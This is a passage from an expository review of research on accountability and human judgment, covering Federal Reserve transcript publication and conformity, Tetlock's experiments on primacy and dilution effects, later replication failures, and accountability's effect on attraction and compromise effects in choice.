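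Members did not choose this change to improve their discussions, and it surprised most of them. They had thought they were talking in private, but from then on they knew that outsiders would eventually read every word.

Even before publication, members' public votes differed from what they said in meetings. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, counted members' objections to Greenspan's proposals in the transcripts from 1989 to 1997. Voting members objected aloud to his interest-rate proposal 11.8% of the time, but only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. Some members evidently argued against a policy and then voted for it. Meade suggested that they may have thought frequent dissents would weaken the institution, or that they should support the chairman because he had to defend the decision in Congress. She also cited a study of the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, which found that the justices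 disagreed in 40% of their private conference votes but only 9% of their published decisions.

This was fairly harmless lip service, because the other members had heard the objection and could take it into account, and only the public had not. Publishing the transcripts risked making members stop raising objections in the room as well.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested whether this happened. They built a model of committee members with career concerns and compared how often members disagreed aloud with Greenspan before and after the change, using data from 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997. Members dissented less once they knew their words would become public, and Meade and Stasavage took this as evidence of conformity.

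There are two reasons for caution. First, Meade corrected her 2005 figures for voiced disagreement, which were originally 28% for voters and 34% for non-voters. The corrected figure for non-voters is 19.3%. She said the conclusions of the 2005 article still held, but she did not say whether the error affected the 2008 paper, which covers the same years. Second, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of publicity from the effects of other changes in the 1990s, such as those in the economy.

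### Better preparation and less debate

Hansen and colleagues tried to address the second problem. They used software to count words, questions and numbers, and to sort what members said into 40 topics. They analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members described the economy, usually from material they had prepared over several weeks. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded. Any improvement in preparation due to publicity should show most clearly in the first part, and any increase in conformity mostly in the second, where members had a definite position to agree or disagree with.

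Between 1989 and 1997, the 19 members who were serving at the time of the change became wordier and less interactive. In the policy discussion, each of them spoke 30% more words and quoted 45% more numbers, but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. This sounds like people reading from scripts. But the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, and if the editors removed short interjections, some of the drop in statements would come from the editing.

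Hansen and colleagues therefore compared how much new and experienced members changed. Anything that affected a whole meeting, such as a recession or an editor, should have affected both equally. If career concerns mattered, the new members should have changed more. The table gives the extra change for a member with 20 fewer years of experience in the Federal Reserve system, as a percentage of the average before November 1993. Figures marked "n.s." are not statistically significant.

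| What members did | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of statements | −6% (n.s.) | −34% |
| Questions asked | −3% (n.s.) | −52% |
| Numbers quoted | +48% | +78% |
| Concentration on a few topics | −5% (n.s.) | +9% |
| Similarity to the committee's average topics | −7% | +6% |
| Estimated chance of voicing no dissent | not measured | +4% |

In discussions of the economy, less experienced members quoted more data and raised topics that their colleagues did not, which suggests that they prepared more. In discussions of policy at the same meetings, they withdrew from the debate, kept to fewer topics and became less likely to disagree with Greenspan, which suggests that they also conformed more.

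The evidence for better preparation is stronger than the evidence for less dissent. The fall in dissent is about three percentage points, and it is a statistical estimate based on the topics each member talked about. When Hansen and colleagues instead used the dissents that Meade and Stasavage had identified by reading the transcripts, the difference between new and experienced members was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. The difference also lost significance when they sorted the text into 70 topics instead of 40. The drop in questions and statements doesn't depend on sorting topics, but a member who asks fewer questions may be conforming or may have come with a prepared speech.

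Some of the disagreement may also have moved into private conversations. In the week before a meeting, Greenspan used to visit the other governors one by one to explain what he was thinking of proposing. If they began raising their objections then, the transcripts would show a conformity that did not exist. Hansen and colleagues tested this by looking only at the regional presidents, who did not work in the same buildings as Greenspan. The main results became stronger, so private talks with governors probably don't explain them. The researchers also repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990 and found almost none of the same effects, which makes it less likely that new members were already moving in this direction.

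### Whether the committee decided better

Hansen and colleagues wanted to know whether the information added by preparation outweighed the information hidden by conformity. They measured a member's influence by checking whether other members later talked about the topics that member had raised. After 1993, the influence of less experienced members on the whole committee's next meeting rose by 1% to 6% compared with that of veterans, and their influence on Greenspan rose by 2% to 12%, depending on how one measures the similarity of what members said. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity.

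This measures the value of what people say only indirectly. A member who guessed well what Greenspan would talk about next would also score as influential, and guessing what the chairman thinks is a large part of conforming. New members did raise more unusual topics in the discussion of the economy, which counts against this explanation. But influence from one meeting to the next was measured on the policy discussion, where new members had become more like their colleagues.

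Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, tried to estimate directly how often members recommended the right policy. They used deliberations from 1970 to 2008 and a model in which members differ in skill, in their leaning towards high or low interest rates, and in how much they care about their reputation. They estimate that publicity led to more mistakes in booms and fewer in recessions, and that it improved recommendations overall because the economy was more often in the state the model treats as a recession.

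They explained the improvement differently from Hansen and colleagues. They doubted that extra effort mattered much, since members already had large staffs and strong reasons to take interest rates seriously. In their model, the benefit comes mainly from members holding back their personal leanings to look competent and unbiased. A member who always favours low rates, for example, becomes less willing to show it. Concern for reputation can therefore push people towards what an unbiased expert would say, which helps when their own preferences would have misled them.

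Iaryczower and colleagues also found that publicity affected the governors and the regional presidents differently. Conformity for the sake of reputation was close to zero before 1993. Afterwards it rose among the governors and fell among the regional presidents, who responded more to conditions in their own regions. The presidents answer to the boards of their own banks as well as to Washington, so having divided audiences may have made simple conformity less attractive to them. But the researchers calculated the rate of correct recommendations from their model and had no independent record of which policy was right, so these results depend on the model's assumptions.

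The five-year delay may also have made publicity less harmful. Someone who reads a transcript five years later knows what happened to inflation and unemployment after the meeting, so the committee's situation is closer to the version of the example in which the audience learns the truth and honesty is rewarded. Experts have more reason to say what their audience expects to hear when it reads their opinions the same day and judges them before the outcome is known.

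## When expecting questions improves judgment

The 1989 experiment found signs of pre-emptive self-criticism in people who had not yet taken a position and did not know their audience's views. But it used political questions with no right answer, so it could not show whether self-criticism improves judgment. Tetlock ran several experiments in the 1980s using tasks in which psychologists can recognise a mistake, and these are still the main evidence that accountability can make people judge better.

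### From an expected question to a better answer

Suppose a museum asks a curator whether a painting is genuine. She will present her conclusion to the trustees next week and doesn't know what they hope to hear. If she says the painting is genuine, one trustee may ask about a gap in its sales records, and if she says it is a forgery, another may ask how the forger got the signature so right. So she asks herself these questions first, which sends her back to the evidence that doesn't fit her first impression, such as a white pigment in the paint that nobody sold until after the painter's death. Since she hasn't told anyone what she thinks, she can change her mind without embarrassment. But if she knows nothing about pigments, she will never think of the most important objection.

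Some evidence suggests that accountable people consider more of the available information. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, describe an experiment in which groups chose an employee for a home for young offenders, using 16 facts about each applicant. Groups that expected to write a letter explaining how they had reached their decision considered more of the facts than other groups did, and did so more consistently across applicants. But the facts ranged from years of experience in social work to whether the applicant smoked, so considering more of them was not necessarily an improvement.

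Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, used the term "epistemic freezing" for settling on a judgment and becoming less aware of the alternatives and of evidence against it. In three experiments with 200 high-school students and 144 teacher trainees, they tested whether freezing could explain the influence of first impressions, ethnic stereotypes and arbitrary starting numbers. They expected time pressure to increase freezing and concern about being evaluated to reduce it. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, their chapter on intelligence analysis for the National Academies, cite this work to support the claim that accountability makes people take evidence against their hypothesis more seriously. The work matters partly because it came from a laboratory other than Tetlock's.

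### A murder case and an assigned essay

In *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983), Tetlock gave volunteers evidence about a murder suspect and asked them to judge whether he was guilty. Some read the evidence against him before the evidence in his favour, while others read it in the opposite order. Everyone had the same facts, so the order should have made no difference. But among volunteers who did not expect to justify their judgment, those who read the incriminating evidence first were more inclined to think him guilty. Psychologists call this a primacy effect.

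Volunteers who learned before reading that they would have to justify their judgment showed no primacy effect and remembered more of the evidence. Those who learned this only after reading, but before giving their judgment, were as influenced by the order of the evidence as volunteers who did not have to justify theirs.

Accountability seems to have worked here by changing how people read the evidence. If it had only made them more careful about what they said, the late warning should have helped too, since it came before they answered. Someone who decides on page two that the suspect is guilty will probably read his alibi on page five as a lie. A warning after the last page can make her think harder, but mostly about a case against him that she remembers as stronger than it was.

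This also means people may need the warning earlier than the 1989 experiment suggests. In that experiment, people's thinking became simpler only after they had stated a position. The volunteers in the murder case who were warned late had only formed an impression, but that was enough to make the warning useless.

If the order of the evidence changes people's judgments, at least some of those judgments must be wrong. But removing the primacy effect doesn't guarantee the right verdict, because two groups that agree could both be wrong about the suspect.

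Tetlock found a similar pattern in 1985 with a different error, the tendency to explain people's actions by their character or beliefs and overlook their circumstances. Volunteers read an essay for or against affirmative action and judged what its writer really believed. They also learned whether the writer had chosen that side or been assigned it. An assigned essay is weak evidence of its writer's beliefs, but volunteers who did not expect to justify their impressions still tended to assume that the writer meant it. Those who learned before reading that they would have to justify their impressions made more allowance for the assignment. Again, learning this only after reading made no difference.

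This experiment comes closer to measuring a mistake, but it doesn't establish exactly how much people should infer from an assigned essay, since an unusually passionate one might be some evidence of its writer's beliefs. Tetlock could still show that people warned in advance paid more attention to a relevant fact that others tended to ignore.

### Predictions with a right answer

Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, showed volunteers how real people had responded to 16 items from a personality questionnaire. The volunteers described each person, predicted the person's responses to further items, and said how confident they were. The researchers could check the predictions against the person's actual responses. Volunteers who knew from the start that they would have to justify their views made more accurate predictions than those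 who did not expect to justify them or who found out only after seeing the responses. They also described the people in more complex ways.

Their confidence also matched how often they were right more closely, which psychologists call being better calibrated. Someone who is 90% sure of each of twenty predictions should get about eighteen right, and if she gets only fourteen right she is overconfident. Better calibration is useful even when the predictions don't improve, because other people can then tell which ones to rely on. Tetlock and Mellers also cite a 1996 study by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates as evidence that accountability can improve calibration.

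This is the most important of the early experiments because it linked more complex thinking to more accurate answers. Paying attention was also likely to help with this task. The volunteers had the questionnaire responses in front of them, and people who answer one item cautiously tend to answer similar items cautiously. A careful reader could see such patterns without special training.

The experiments in which students graded their own essays are harder to interpret. Accountable students gave themselves lower grades, but Sedikides and colleagues did not have anyone else grade the essays, so it is unclear whether the lower grades were more accurate. The researchers also acknowledged that their measure could not distinguish a real change in what students thought of their work from a wish to look modest.

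In the fourth experiment, students learned that their reader, Chris Becker, was either very judgmental and would examine every sentence, or relaxed and non-judgmental. Accountable students gave themselves an average of 6.37 on the 11-point scale with the judgmental reader and 7.78 with the relaxed one. The unaccountable students averaged 7.79, so accountability to a relaxed reader had almost no effect. Students may examine their work more critically when they expect a critical reader. Or they may be conforming, guessing that a harsh reader will think little of their essay and lowering their grades to match.

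The size of the effect also varied. Accountability lowered the grades by about 2.1 standard deviations in the second experiment, but by only about 0.45 in the first and 0.4 in the fourth, although the instructions were similar. These figures were calculated from the published test statistics. The second experiment, which had 82 students, probably exaggerates how much accountability usually lowers the grades people give themselves.

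### The conditions for improvement

In their 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that only a narrow kind of accountability reliably leads to self-critical thinking. People must learn that they will have to justify their judgment before they form an opinion, and the audience must meet five conditions:

- its views are unknown;
- it is interested in accuracy;
- it is interested in how people reach their judgments, and not only in the result;
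- it is reasonably well informed;
- it has a legitimate reason for asking.

The best-supported condition is that people must be warned early. Tetlock compared early and late warnings in the experiments on the murder case, the assigned essay and the personality predictions, and only the early warnings helped. The evidence that the audience's views must be unknown comes mainly from the experiments on political attitudes, and Green's experiment with divided audiences suggests that this condition is not strictly necessary.

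An audience's interest in accuracy matters because people prepare for the questions they expect. If the curator's trustees only want a good story for the exhibition catalogue, she will prepare one, but if they want to know whether the painting is genuine, she has a reason to look for evidence that it isn't. Trustees who are interested in her method also give her a reason to check each step of her reasoning, while those who ask only for a verdict may leave her worrying about how they will react to it.

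The audience must know enough to notice a bad argument, because otherwise a plausible argument will persuade them just as well as a sound one. But they don't always need to be experts, since accountability made students grade their essays more modestly even when the audience was a high-school senior.

Legitimacy matters because people who think a questioner has no right to ask have little reason to examine their own reasoning, and may instead try to avoid the question or give an answer that reveals nothing. Sedikides and colleagues cite two earlier studies, from 1978 and 1992, in which being accountable to an audience they saw as legitimate led people to make more accurate and complex evaluations.

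Lerner and Tetlock drew these conditions from many experiments, most of which varied only one or two of them. This makes it hard to say how much less self-critically people think when one condition is missing, or whether a strong interest in accuracy could make up for an audience whose views people can guess. Even when people do think more self-critically, whether their judgment improves depends on what was causing their mistakes.

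### Effort cannot supply missing knowledge

*Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* (Axt, Yang and Deshpande, 2022) adds a condition about the mistake itself in its summary of the earlier research. Accountability reduces a bias only if people were failing to use all the relevant information or to pay attention to how they were deciding. The murder case fits this condition well because all the evidence was on the page, and anyone who read the later pages as carefully as the earlier ones could avoid the primacy effect.

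Other mistakes happen because people don't know how to use the information. Suppose 1% of the women who get a certain scan have cancer. The scan detects 80% of cancers, but also gives a positive result for 10% of women without cancer. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, while 99 of the 990 women without cancer also test positive. So 8 of the 107 women who test positive have cancer, or about 7.5%. Many people would say that a woman with a positive result has about an 80% chance of having cancer.

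A person who doesn't know that she has to combine these numbers can think about them for a long time without getting closer to the right answer. Expecting to justify her answer may only lead her to prepare a better defence of 80%. Axt and To describe research in which people reasoned better after training that used numbers of cases ("10 of every 1,000 women") instead of percentages. The training gave them a form of the problem they could work with, which extra effort alone would not have done.

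Sometimes the evidence isn't good enough. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of analysts who must judge whether a country is developing nuclear weapons, when some innocent countries behave just like guilty ones. Suppose ten countries show the same ambiguous signs and four are developing weapons. An analyst has no basis for treating any of the ten differently. She will be wrong about six countries if she says they are all developing weapons, and about four if she says none are.

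Accountability can't help her tell these countries apart, but it can change which mistakes she makes. If her superiors would never forgive her for missing a weapons programme, she will probably say that all ten countries have one. She then misses no programmes but falsely accuses six countries. She is now wrong more often, although her superiors might think that accountability has made her more vigilant.

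Telling people early that they will be questioned might prevent mistakes that a careful person with the same information and training would have avoided. To avoid other mistakes, people probably need training, a better presentation of the information, or more evidence.

### What later experiments found

The finding that accountable people work harder has held up fairly well. Longer decision times were the most common effect among the experiments in the systematic review *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*. *Issue prioritisation decisions by local politicians* (Lerusse, 2024) found the same effect in a sample of 1,291 elected politicians in Belgium rather than student volunteers.

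Lerusse showed the politicians six facts about the performance of fictitious primary schools. One was bad news about pupils' reading and one was good news about their writing. Either the bad news came first and the good news fifth, or the other way round. The politicians then rated, from 0 to 100, how necessary it was to prioritize improving primary education. Because Tetlock's late warning had failed, Lerusse told some of the politicians at the start that they would have to justify their rating.

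Politicians who expected to justify their ratings spent an average of 48.1 seconds on the evidence, about 22% longer than the 39.6 seconds the others spent. But their reading times also varied much more, so a few very slow readers may account for part of the difference. This group was also more likely to drop out of the survey, and those who stayed may have been more conscientious.

The extra time did not change their decisions. Those who did not have to justify anything gave an average rating of 61.2 when the bad news came first and 62.7 when the good news came first, a difference well within chance. Because this group showed no primacy effect, the experiment can't show whether accountability would have removed one. It does show that closer attention to the evidence doesn't necessarily change a judgment.

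Axt and colleagues ran two large preregistered tests on a task that does produce a bias. (Preregistering means publishing the planned analysis before seeing the results, which makes it harder to report only the favourable ones.) Volunteers accepted or rejected 64 applicants to an imaginary honour society based on their grades, interview scores and letters of recommendation. Each application also included a photograph. Volunteers tended to apply a lower standard to attractive applicants, who were no better qualified than the others.

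Some volunteers read a warning that researchers would review their decisions for errors. The warning had no detectable effect on the bias or on accuracy in either test. In the first test, which compared about 1,000 people, accuracy was 67.3% with the warning and 67.5% without it. In the second, which compared about 740, it was 65.9% with the warning and 66.3% without it. The tests were large enough to make anything more than a small benefit unlikely. In separate surveys by Axt and colleagues, almost half of respondents had predicted that the warning would reduce the bias.

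More attention could have prevented some of these errors. When Axt and colleagues made volunteers wait four seconds before deciding on each applicant, accuracy rose to about 69% in both tests. The warning apparently did not make people take that extra care, perhaps because nobody asked them to explain anything and anonymous online volunteers have little to fear from a researcher who checks their answers. Most volunteers also believed afterwards that they had treated attractive and unattractive applicants equally, so they may not have seen anything to correct.

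In *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, Lu, Miazek and Bocian (2025) asked people to give reasons for their judgments, in preregistered studies of the tendency to think better of wrongdoers whose actions benefit us. In one study, volunteers typed out tongue twisters, and a fictitious "decider" then divided a penalty for mistakes between each volunteer and another participant, who was also fictitious. The volunteers had supposedly made almost twice as many mistakes as the other participant, so a fair decider gave them the larger share of the penalty and an unfair one gave them the smaller share. On a 7-point scale of moral character, the volunteers rated the unfair decider who favoured them at 4.33 and the fair one at 4.13.

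Some of the 967 volunteers knew from the start that they would have to explain their impressions, and later did so in writing. Their bias was not reliably smaller than that of the others. In another study, with 644 volunteers, the accountable ones expected an audio-recorded interview about why they judged characters in short stories as they did, such as a student who cheated in an exam. Expecting the interview showed no sign of reducing the bias either. A further study with 641 volunteers found no benefit from accountability for either the method or the result.

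These studies seriously challenge the idea that asking for reasons generally makes people less biased, but the last two are weaker evidence than their size suggests. Lu and colleagues chose the number of volunteers to detect the bias itself, and detecting a reduction in a bias usually takes many more people. It is also unclear whether the comparison groups felt unaccountable. The 644-person study asked people whether they expected to explain their judgments, using a scale where 4 meant "not sure". Those who had heard nothing about an interview averaged 4.61, compared with 5.50 for the accountable group. These problems are smaller in the study with the decider, because its sample was large enough to detect a fairly small reduction and its comparison group was promised confidentiality.

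Lu and colleagues suggested that accountability failed because people don't notice the self-interest bias in themselves. Someone who likes the decider for sparing her money will believe she likes him because he is decent. When she prepares to justify her opinion, she will look for evidence of his decency and won't think to ask whether the money influenced her. This would explain why a bias can survive sincere self-criticism. But being unaware of a bias can't be the whole explanation, because Lu and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which expecting an interview removed a similar bias in favour of people one agrees with. A short lesson about the self-interest bias removed it in one of their own studies but not in another.

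The most encouraging later result comes from professional regulators. According to the summary in Utrecht University's *Behavioral studies of public sector accountability*, researchers adapted a classic experiment and gave regulators and students a task with conflicting and incomplete information. Accountability improved the regulators' decision times and recall, and they showed no recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to what they read last. This resembles the murder case, although the error there was giving too much weight to what came first.

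The murder-case, assigned-essay and personality-prediction experiments appear to have no published direct replications. The finding that an early warning improves judgment while a late one doesn't therefore depends heavily on small groups of students whom Tetlock and his colleagues studied in the 1980s. The later failures suggest that the benefit is easy to lose, and that telling people someone will check or ask for reasons is not enough to produce it. They don't refute the finding, because their volunteers were mostly anonymous people online who never met their audience. A good test would repeat the personality-prediction task with several hundred people and a real conversation at the end, since that task has answers that researchers can use to check both accuracy and confidence.

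## When more thought makes judgment worse

Accountability helped in the murder case because people would otherwise have neglected evidence that mattered. But in *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect* (1989), Tetlock and Boettger predicted that accountable people would do worse when only one or two facts matter and they are mixed with irrelevant ones, because they would try to use everything they had read.

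In the dilution effect, adding irrelevant facts to relevant ones makes people's predictions less extreme. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described it in 1981. People who learned that a student studied 31 hours a week expected him to get high grades, but they expected lower grades if they also learned, for example, how many plants he kept. The usual explanation is that people judge how closely he resembles their picture of a top student, and the detail about plants weakens the resemblance.

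This is a mistake if the added facts really are irrelevant. Suppose students who study 31 hours a week average a grade of 3.6, and those among them who play tennis also average 3.6. Then learning that one of these students plays tennis is no reason to change the grade you predict for that student.

### Predicting Robert's grades

Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grade average of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. One group learned nothing else about him. A second group also read irrelevant facts, such as that his friends thought him honest, that he played tennis or racquetball three or four times a month, and that he had never dated anyone for longer than two months. A third group read further facts that supported the impression given by his study hours, and a fourth read facts that contradicted it, such as that the Robert who studied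 31 hours found most of his courses boring.

Before reading anything, half the students learned that they would have a tape-recorded interview about the information people use to form impressions. The other half heard that nobody could trace their answers. Combining these variations gave 16 groups of ten students. Everyone wrote their thoughts for five minutes and then made a prediction. Students were instructed to predict 3.0, roughly the university's average, if they had learned nothing useful.

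The researchers counted a fact as irrelevant only if at least 80% of 45 other students rated it worthless for predicting grades. Further groups confirmed that the facts were still worthless when read together and didn't suggest an average student.

Predictions for the two versions of Robert were almost mirror images around 3.0, so Tetlock and Boettger combined them and analysed how far each prediction was from 3.0. Irrelevant facts, such as his honesty and his tennis, cut the average distance from 0.575 to 0.315 among unaccountable students, and from 0.62 to 0.11 among accountable students, who were preparing to explain their reasoning. For the Robert who studies 31 hours a week, the irrelevant facts lowered accountable students' predictions from about 3.62 to 3.11, hardly better than average.

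In a second task, the students rated how likely David, a psychotherapy patient, was to be a child abuser. They used an 11-point scale, where 6 meant no more or less likely than anyone else. Some read that he had violent sexual fantasies and a serious drinking problem, while others read that he wanted to adopt a second child and volunteered at a school. The irrelevant facts included his IQ of 110, a skiing injury and his liking for jokes. The table gives the average distance from the midpoint in both tasks.

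| Information | Grades, unaccountable | Grades, accountable | Child abuse, unaccountable | Child abuse, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts only | 0.575 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| With irrelevant facts | 0.315 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| With contradicting facts | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| With supporting facts | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

Accountability produced a statistically significant increase in dilution in both tasks. But judging by the number of participants, the same 160 students appear to have done both, so David's case extends the result to different material but not to different people.

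### Caution or misplaced effort

When accountable students had only the relevant facts, their predictions were as extreme as everyone else's. When they read supporting facts, their predictions were more extreme than those of the unaccountable students, slightly for Robert's grades and by a full point for David. These results count against the idea that accountable students moved towards the middle simply because an extreme prediction is embarrassing to defend, since embarrassment should have kept them near the middle whatever they read.

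This rules out a general reluctance to leave the midpoint, but accountable people may still move toward the middle only when a description leaves them unsure. Students reported less confidence when they had read irrelevant or contradicting facts, and accountable students were slightly less confident overall (4.39 against 4.71 in the grades task). Accountability had usefully reduced overconfidence in the personality-prediction task, but here it made people doubt a fact they had good reason to use.

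Accountable students were no better than unaccountable students at distinguishing useful from useless information. Unaccountable students were influenced much more by real evidence against their first impression of David than by his skiing injury and his jokes, with average distances of 0.15 and 1.45. Among accountable students, the two kinds of information had almost the same effect (0.25 and 0.45). Their written thoughts about David were equally complex whichever kind they received, with a mean integrative complexity of 2.10.

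Some of these thoughts show how the students used the irrelevant facts. One decided that Robert's short relationships showed emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another thought that anyone so cheerful must be superficial. A third took his occasional tennis as a sign of energy and expected that energy to help him. These explanations would all sound reasonable in an interview, and a student who had written only "he studies a lot" would have had less to say.

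Tetlock and Boettger thought that more complex thinking caused the extra dilution. Among students who had read irrelevant facts, those who wrote in more complex ways did make more moderate predictions (a correlation of −0.46 in both tasks). But complex thinkers weren't moderate in general, since with supporting facts the correlation was positive, though too weak to be reliable by itself.

The evidence that complexity was the cause is only partial. Among students who had read irrelevant facts, the correlation between being accountable and making an extreme prediction was −0.36 for Robert and −0.35 for David. Adjusting for complexity reduced these to −0.21 and −0.23. The reduced correlations were not statistically significant, but with only 40 students in each comparison, that does not show they had disappeared. In the grades task, the extra dilution under accountability remained significant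 after the adjustment. The researchers also measured complexity but did not vary it, so something else, such as feeling unsure about Robert, could have produced both the mixed thoughts and the moderate prediction.

### How reliable the dilution effect is

The most serious doubt comes from *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction* (Highhouse, Freier and colleagues, 2022), a much larger, preregistered study. It gave 796 people a grade-prediction task, either with relevant information alone or with irrelevant information added, and did not find the effect. Tetlock and Boettger's corresponding comparison, among unaccountable students, had about 20 people in each group, so it could easily have overstated the effect or found one by chance. Accountable people might still dilute their predictions where others don't, but the 1989 result is not a reliable estimate of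 the effect's size.

Dilution does appear in other kinds of judgment. *The Moral Dilution Effect* reports four studies, with 2,535 people in total, in which irrelevant details made judgments of both good and bad people less extreme. The choice of details may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Peters and Rothbart argued in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* that an irrelevant fact matters because it changes how well a person fits a category. A fact that suits the popular image of a hard-working student, such as owning many pens, might then make people expect higher grades rather than more average ones.

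Professional auditors provide a test outside the student laboratory, since they have to find the few signs of fraud in a large amount of harmless information and justify their conclusions to superiors. According to *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence*, earlier studies of auditors had found that accountability made no difference to the size of the dilution effect. But in the paper's own experiment with internal auditors, accountability affected both how often dilution occurred and how large it was.

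The 1989 experiment also can't show directly that accountable students were less accurate, because Robert had no real grades. If hours of study predict grades only weakly, 3.11 might even be a better guess than 3.62. But the experiment can show inconsistency, because students who thought 31 hours of study justified a prediction of 3.62 would have had no good reason to change it on learning that Robert was cheerful.

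### Whether dilution is reasonable in conversation

Tetlock and Boettger raised an objection to their own interpretation. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation expect one another to say only what is relevant. If a friend asks whether to hire Robert and you mention that he has never kept a girlfriend for more than two months, she will assume you are warning her about something. Students who read the same fact in an experiment could reasonably assume the psychologist had included it for a reason. On this view, the students reasoned correctly, but the psychologist misled them by including an irrelevant fact.

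If this is right, dilution should disappear when people stop assuming that everything they are told is relevant. Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, found that it did. In one scenario, they warned half of the participants that some of the information might not matter, and they observed no dilution in that group.

In *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?* (2007), Kemmelmeier reanalysed their data and found little support for that conclusion. He found no support for it in his own experiment with 224 people or in his meta-analysis of the available studies. In his experiment, only people with a strong personal need for structure showed dilution. In *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect* (2007), Igou defended the conversational account and criticised Kemmelmeier's alternative. Kemmelmeier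 rejected most of the objections but accepted that it was still unclear how people's motivation to think about the information affects dilution. That question matters for accountability, which is largely a way of motivating people to think.

Two other findings are hard to explain by politeness towards the experimenter. Meyvis and Janiszewski (2002), in *Consumers' Beliefs about Product Benefits*, found that irrelevant information weakened people's belief that a product would work even after they had acknowledged it was irrelevant. In three experiments with 259 people, Kemmelmeier (2004), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, found that instructions to distinguish relevant from irrelevant facts didn't reduce dilution. It disappeared only when people removed the irrelevant facts before judging. Someone reading a long file might therefore do better to cross out irrelevant facts than to try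 to ignore them.

Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, used a court case to try to keep the evidence from seeming to come from the experimenter. Participants estimated the probability that a man called Siem had assaulted someone, then read further evidence and estimated it again. The relevant evidence was that Siem had repeatedly threatened the victim. The irrelevant evidence was that he walked with long strides and wore bright clothes. When witnesses supplied the evidence, the average estimate rose by 7 percentage points after the threats alone, but fell by 1 point when people also read about his walk and clothes.

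That looks like dilution without a conversational cause, since witnesses often say things that don't matter. But the witness who described Siem's clothes was also unreliable, and her presence may have weakened the whole case against him. In another version of the experiment, which named no witnesses, estimates rose by 9 points without the irrelevant evidence and by 5 points with it. Readers of either version could still have assumed that the summary's writer had a reason for mentioning the clothes.

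The rules of conversation probably don't explain all of the dilution effect, but they could explain why accountability made it larger in 1989. The accountable students expected a conversation, and they had been told it would be about the information people use to form impressions. A student could easily have concluded that she should use plenty of that information. A better test would tell accountable students that a computer had picked the facts at random from Robert's file, so they would have no reason to think anyone wanted them to mention his tennis.

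### Choosing what is easiest to defend

When people have to choose between options and don't know what their audience values, the easiest choice to defend may be one that nobody can criticise, whether or not it is the best.

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, tested this with 372 business students. Some were told that a booklet would list their choices by name, and that the class would evaluate those choices and might ask for justifications. Others were told that their choices were confidential. One choice was between a $1.90 six-pack of beer with a quality rating of 65 and a $2.80 six-pack with a rating of 75. Which is better depends on how much a person cares about quality.

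Some students also saw a third beer, which cost $3.10 and had a rating of 75. Nobody has a reason to buy it, since the $2.80 beer is just as good and cheaper. But anyone who chooses the $2.80 beer can now defend the choice without appealing to taste, by pointing out that it is a better buy than the third beer. Marketing researchers call the resulting shift the attraction effect. Among students with confidential choices, the third beer raised the share choosing the $2.80 beer from 64% to 67%. Among those who might have to justify themselves, it rose from 73% to 87%.

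Other students saw a different third beer, which cost $2.20 and had a rating of 65, making the $1.90 beer look good instead. Of these students, 57% in the confidential group and 53% in the accountable group chose the $2.80 beer. Changing the useless option therefore moved this share by 10 percentage points in the confidential group and 34 in the accountable group. Averaged across the beers and a similar choice between cars, the shift was about 17 points larger in the accountable group.

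Simonson also studied the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when it is in the middle. Students chose among calculators that were more likely to need repair the more functions they had. Some students were offered calculators with 8, 16 and 24 functions, and others were offered 16, 24 and 32. When the 16-function calculator was in the middle, 48% of students chose it, compared with 26% when it was the simplest.

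It is less clear that accountability makes people compromise more. It did in a pilot study with 147 students, but in the main study the compromise effect was only 2.6 points larger in the accountable group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Simonson noted that the instructions seemed to have worked less well at two of the three universities, and that the difference was significant at the third. But singling out one university after the overall test found no significant difference provides only weak evidence.

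A separate survey of 100 students suggests why the two effects might differ. The students thought that choosing the option that clearly beat another would be easier to justify and less likely to attract criticism. They thought a middle option would also attract less criticism but would be no easier to justify, because it isn't the best at anything. Some called people who choose middle options "wishy washy". Compromise may therefore appeal more to people who expect others to see their choice than to people who expect to be asked for their reasons.

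Thinking longer did not protect people from either effect. When Simonson asked graduate students to think aloud, 71% of the choices of a middle option took more words than the median choice, compared with 32% of the other choices. This doesn't show that longer thought caused people to compromise, because people who found a choice difficult probably both thought longer and compromised. These studies also couldn't show which beer or calculator a student would have been happiest with. But the addition of a beer that nobody should buy is a poor reason to change one's preference between the other two.

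Accountability may also make people avoid options whose odds are unknown, which psychologists call ambiguity aversion. Suppose one bag holds 50 red balls and 50 blue ones, and another holds 100 red and blue balls in an unknown mixture. You name a colour, choose a bag and win $100 if you draw that colour. You have no reason to think the second bag holds more of one colour than the other, so either bag gives you an even chance. Many people still prefer the first. If they lose with the second, they may have to explain why they bet without knowing the odds.

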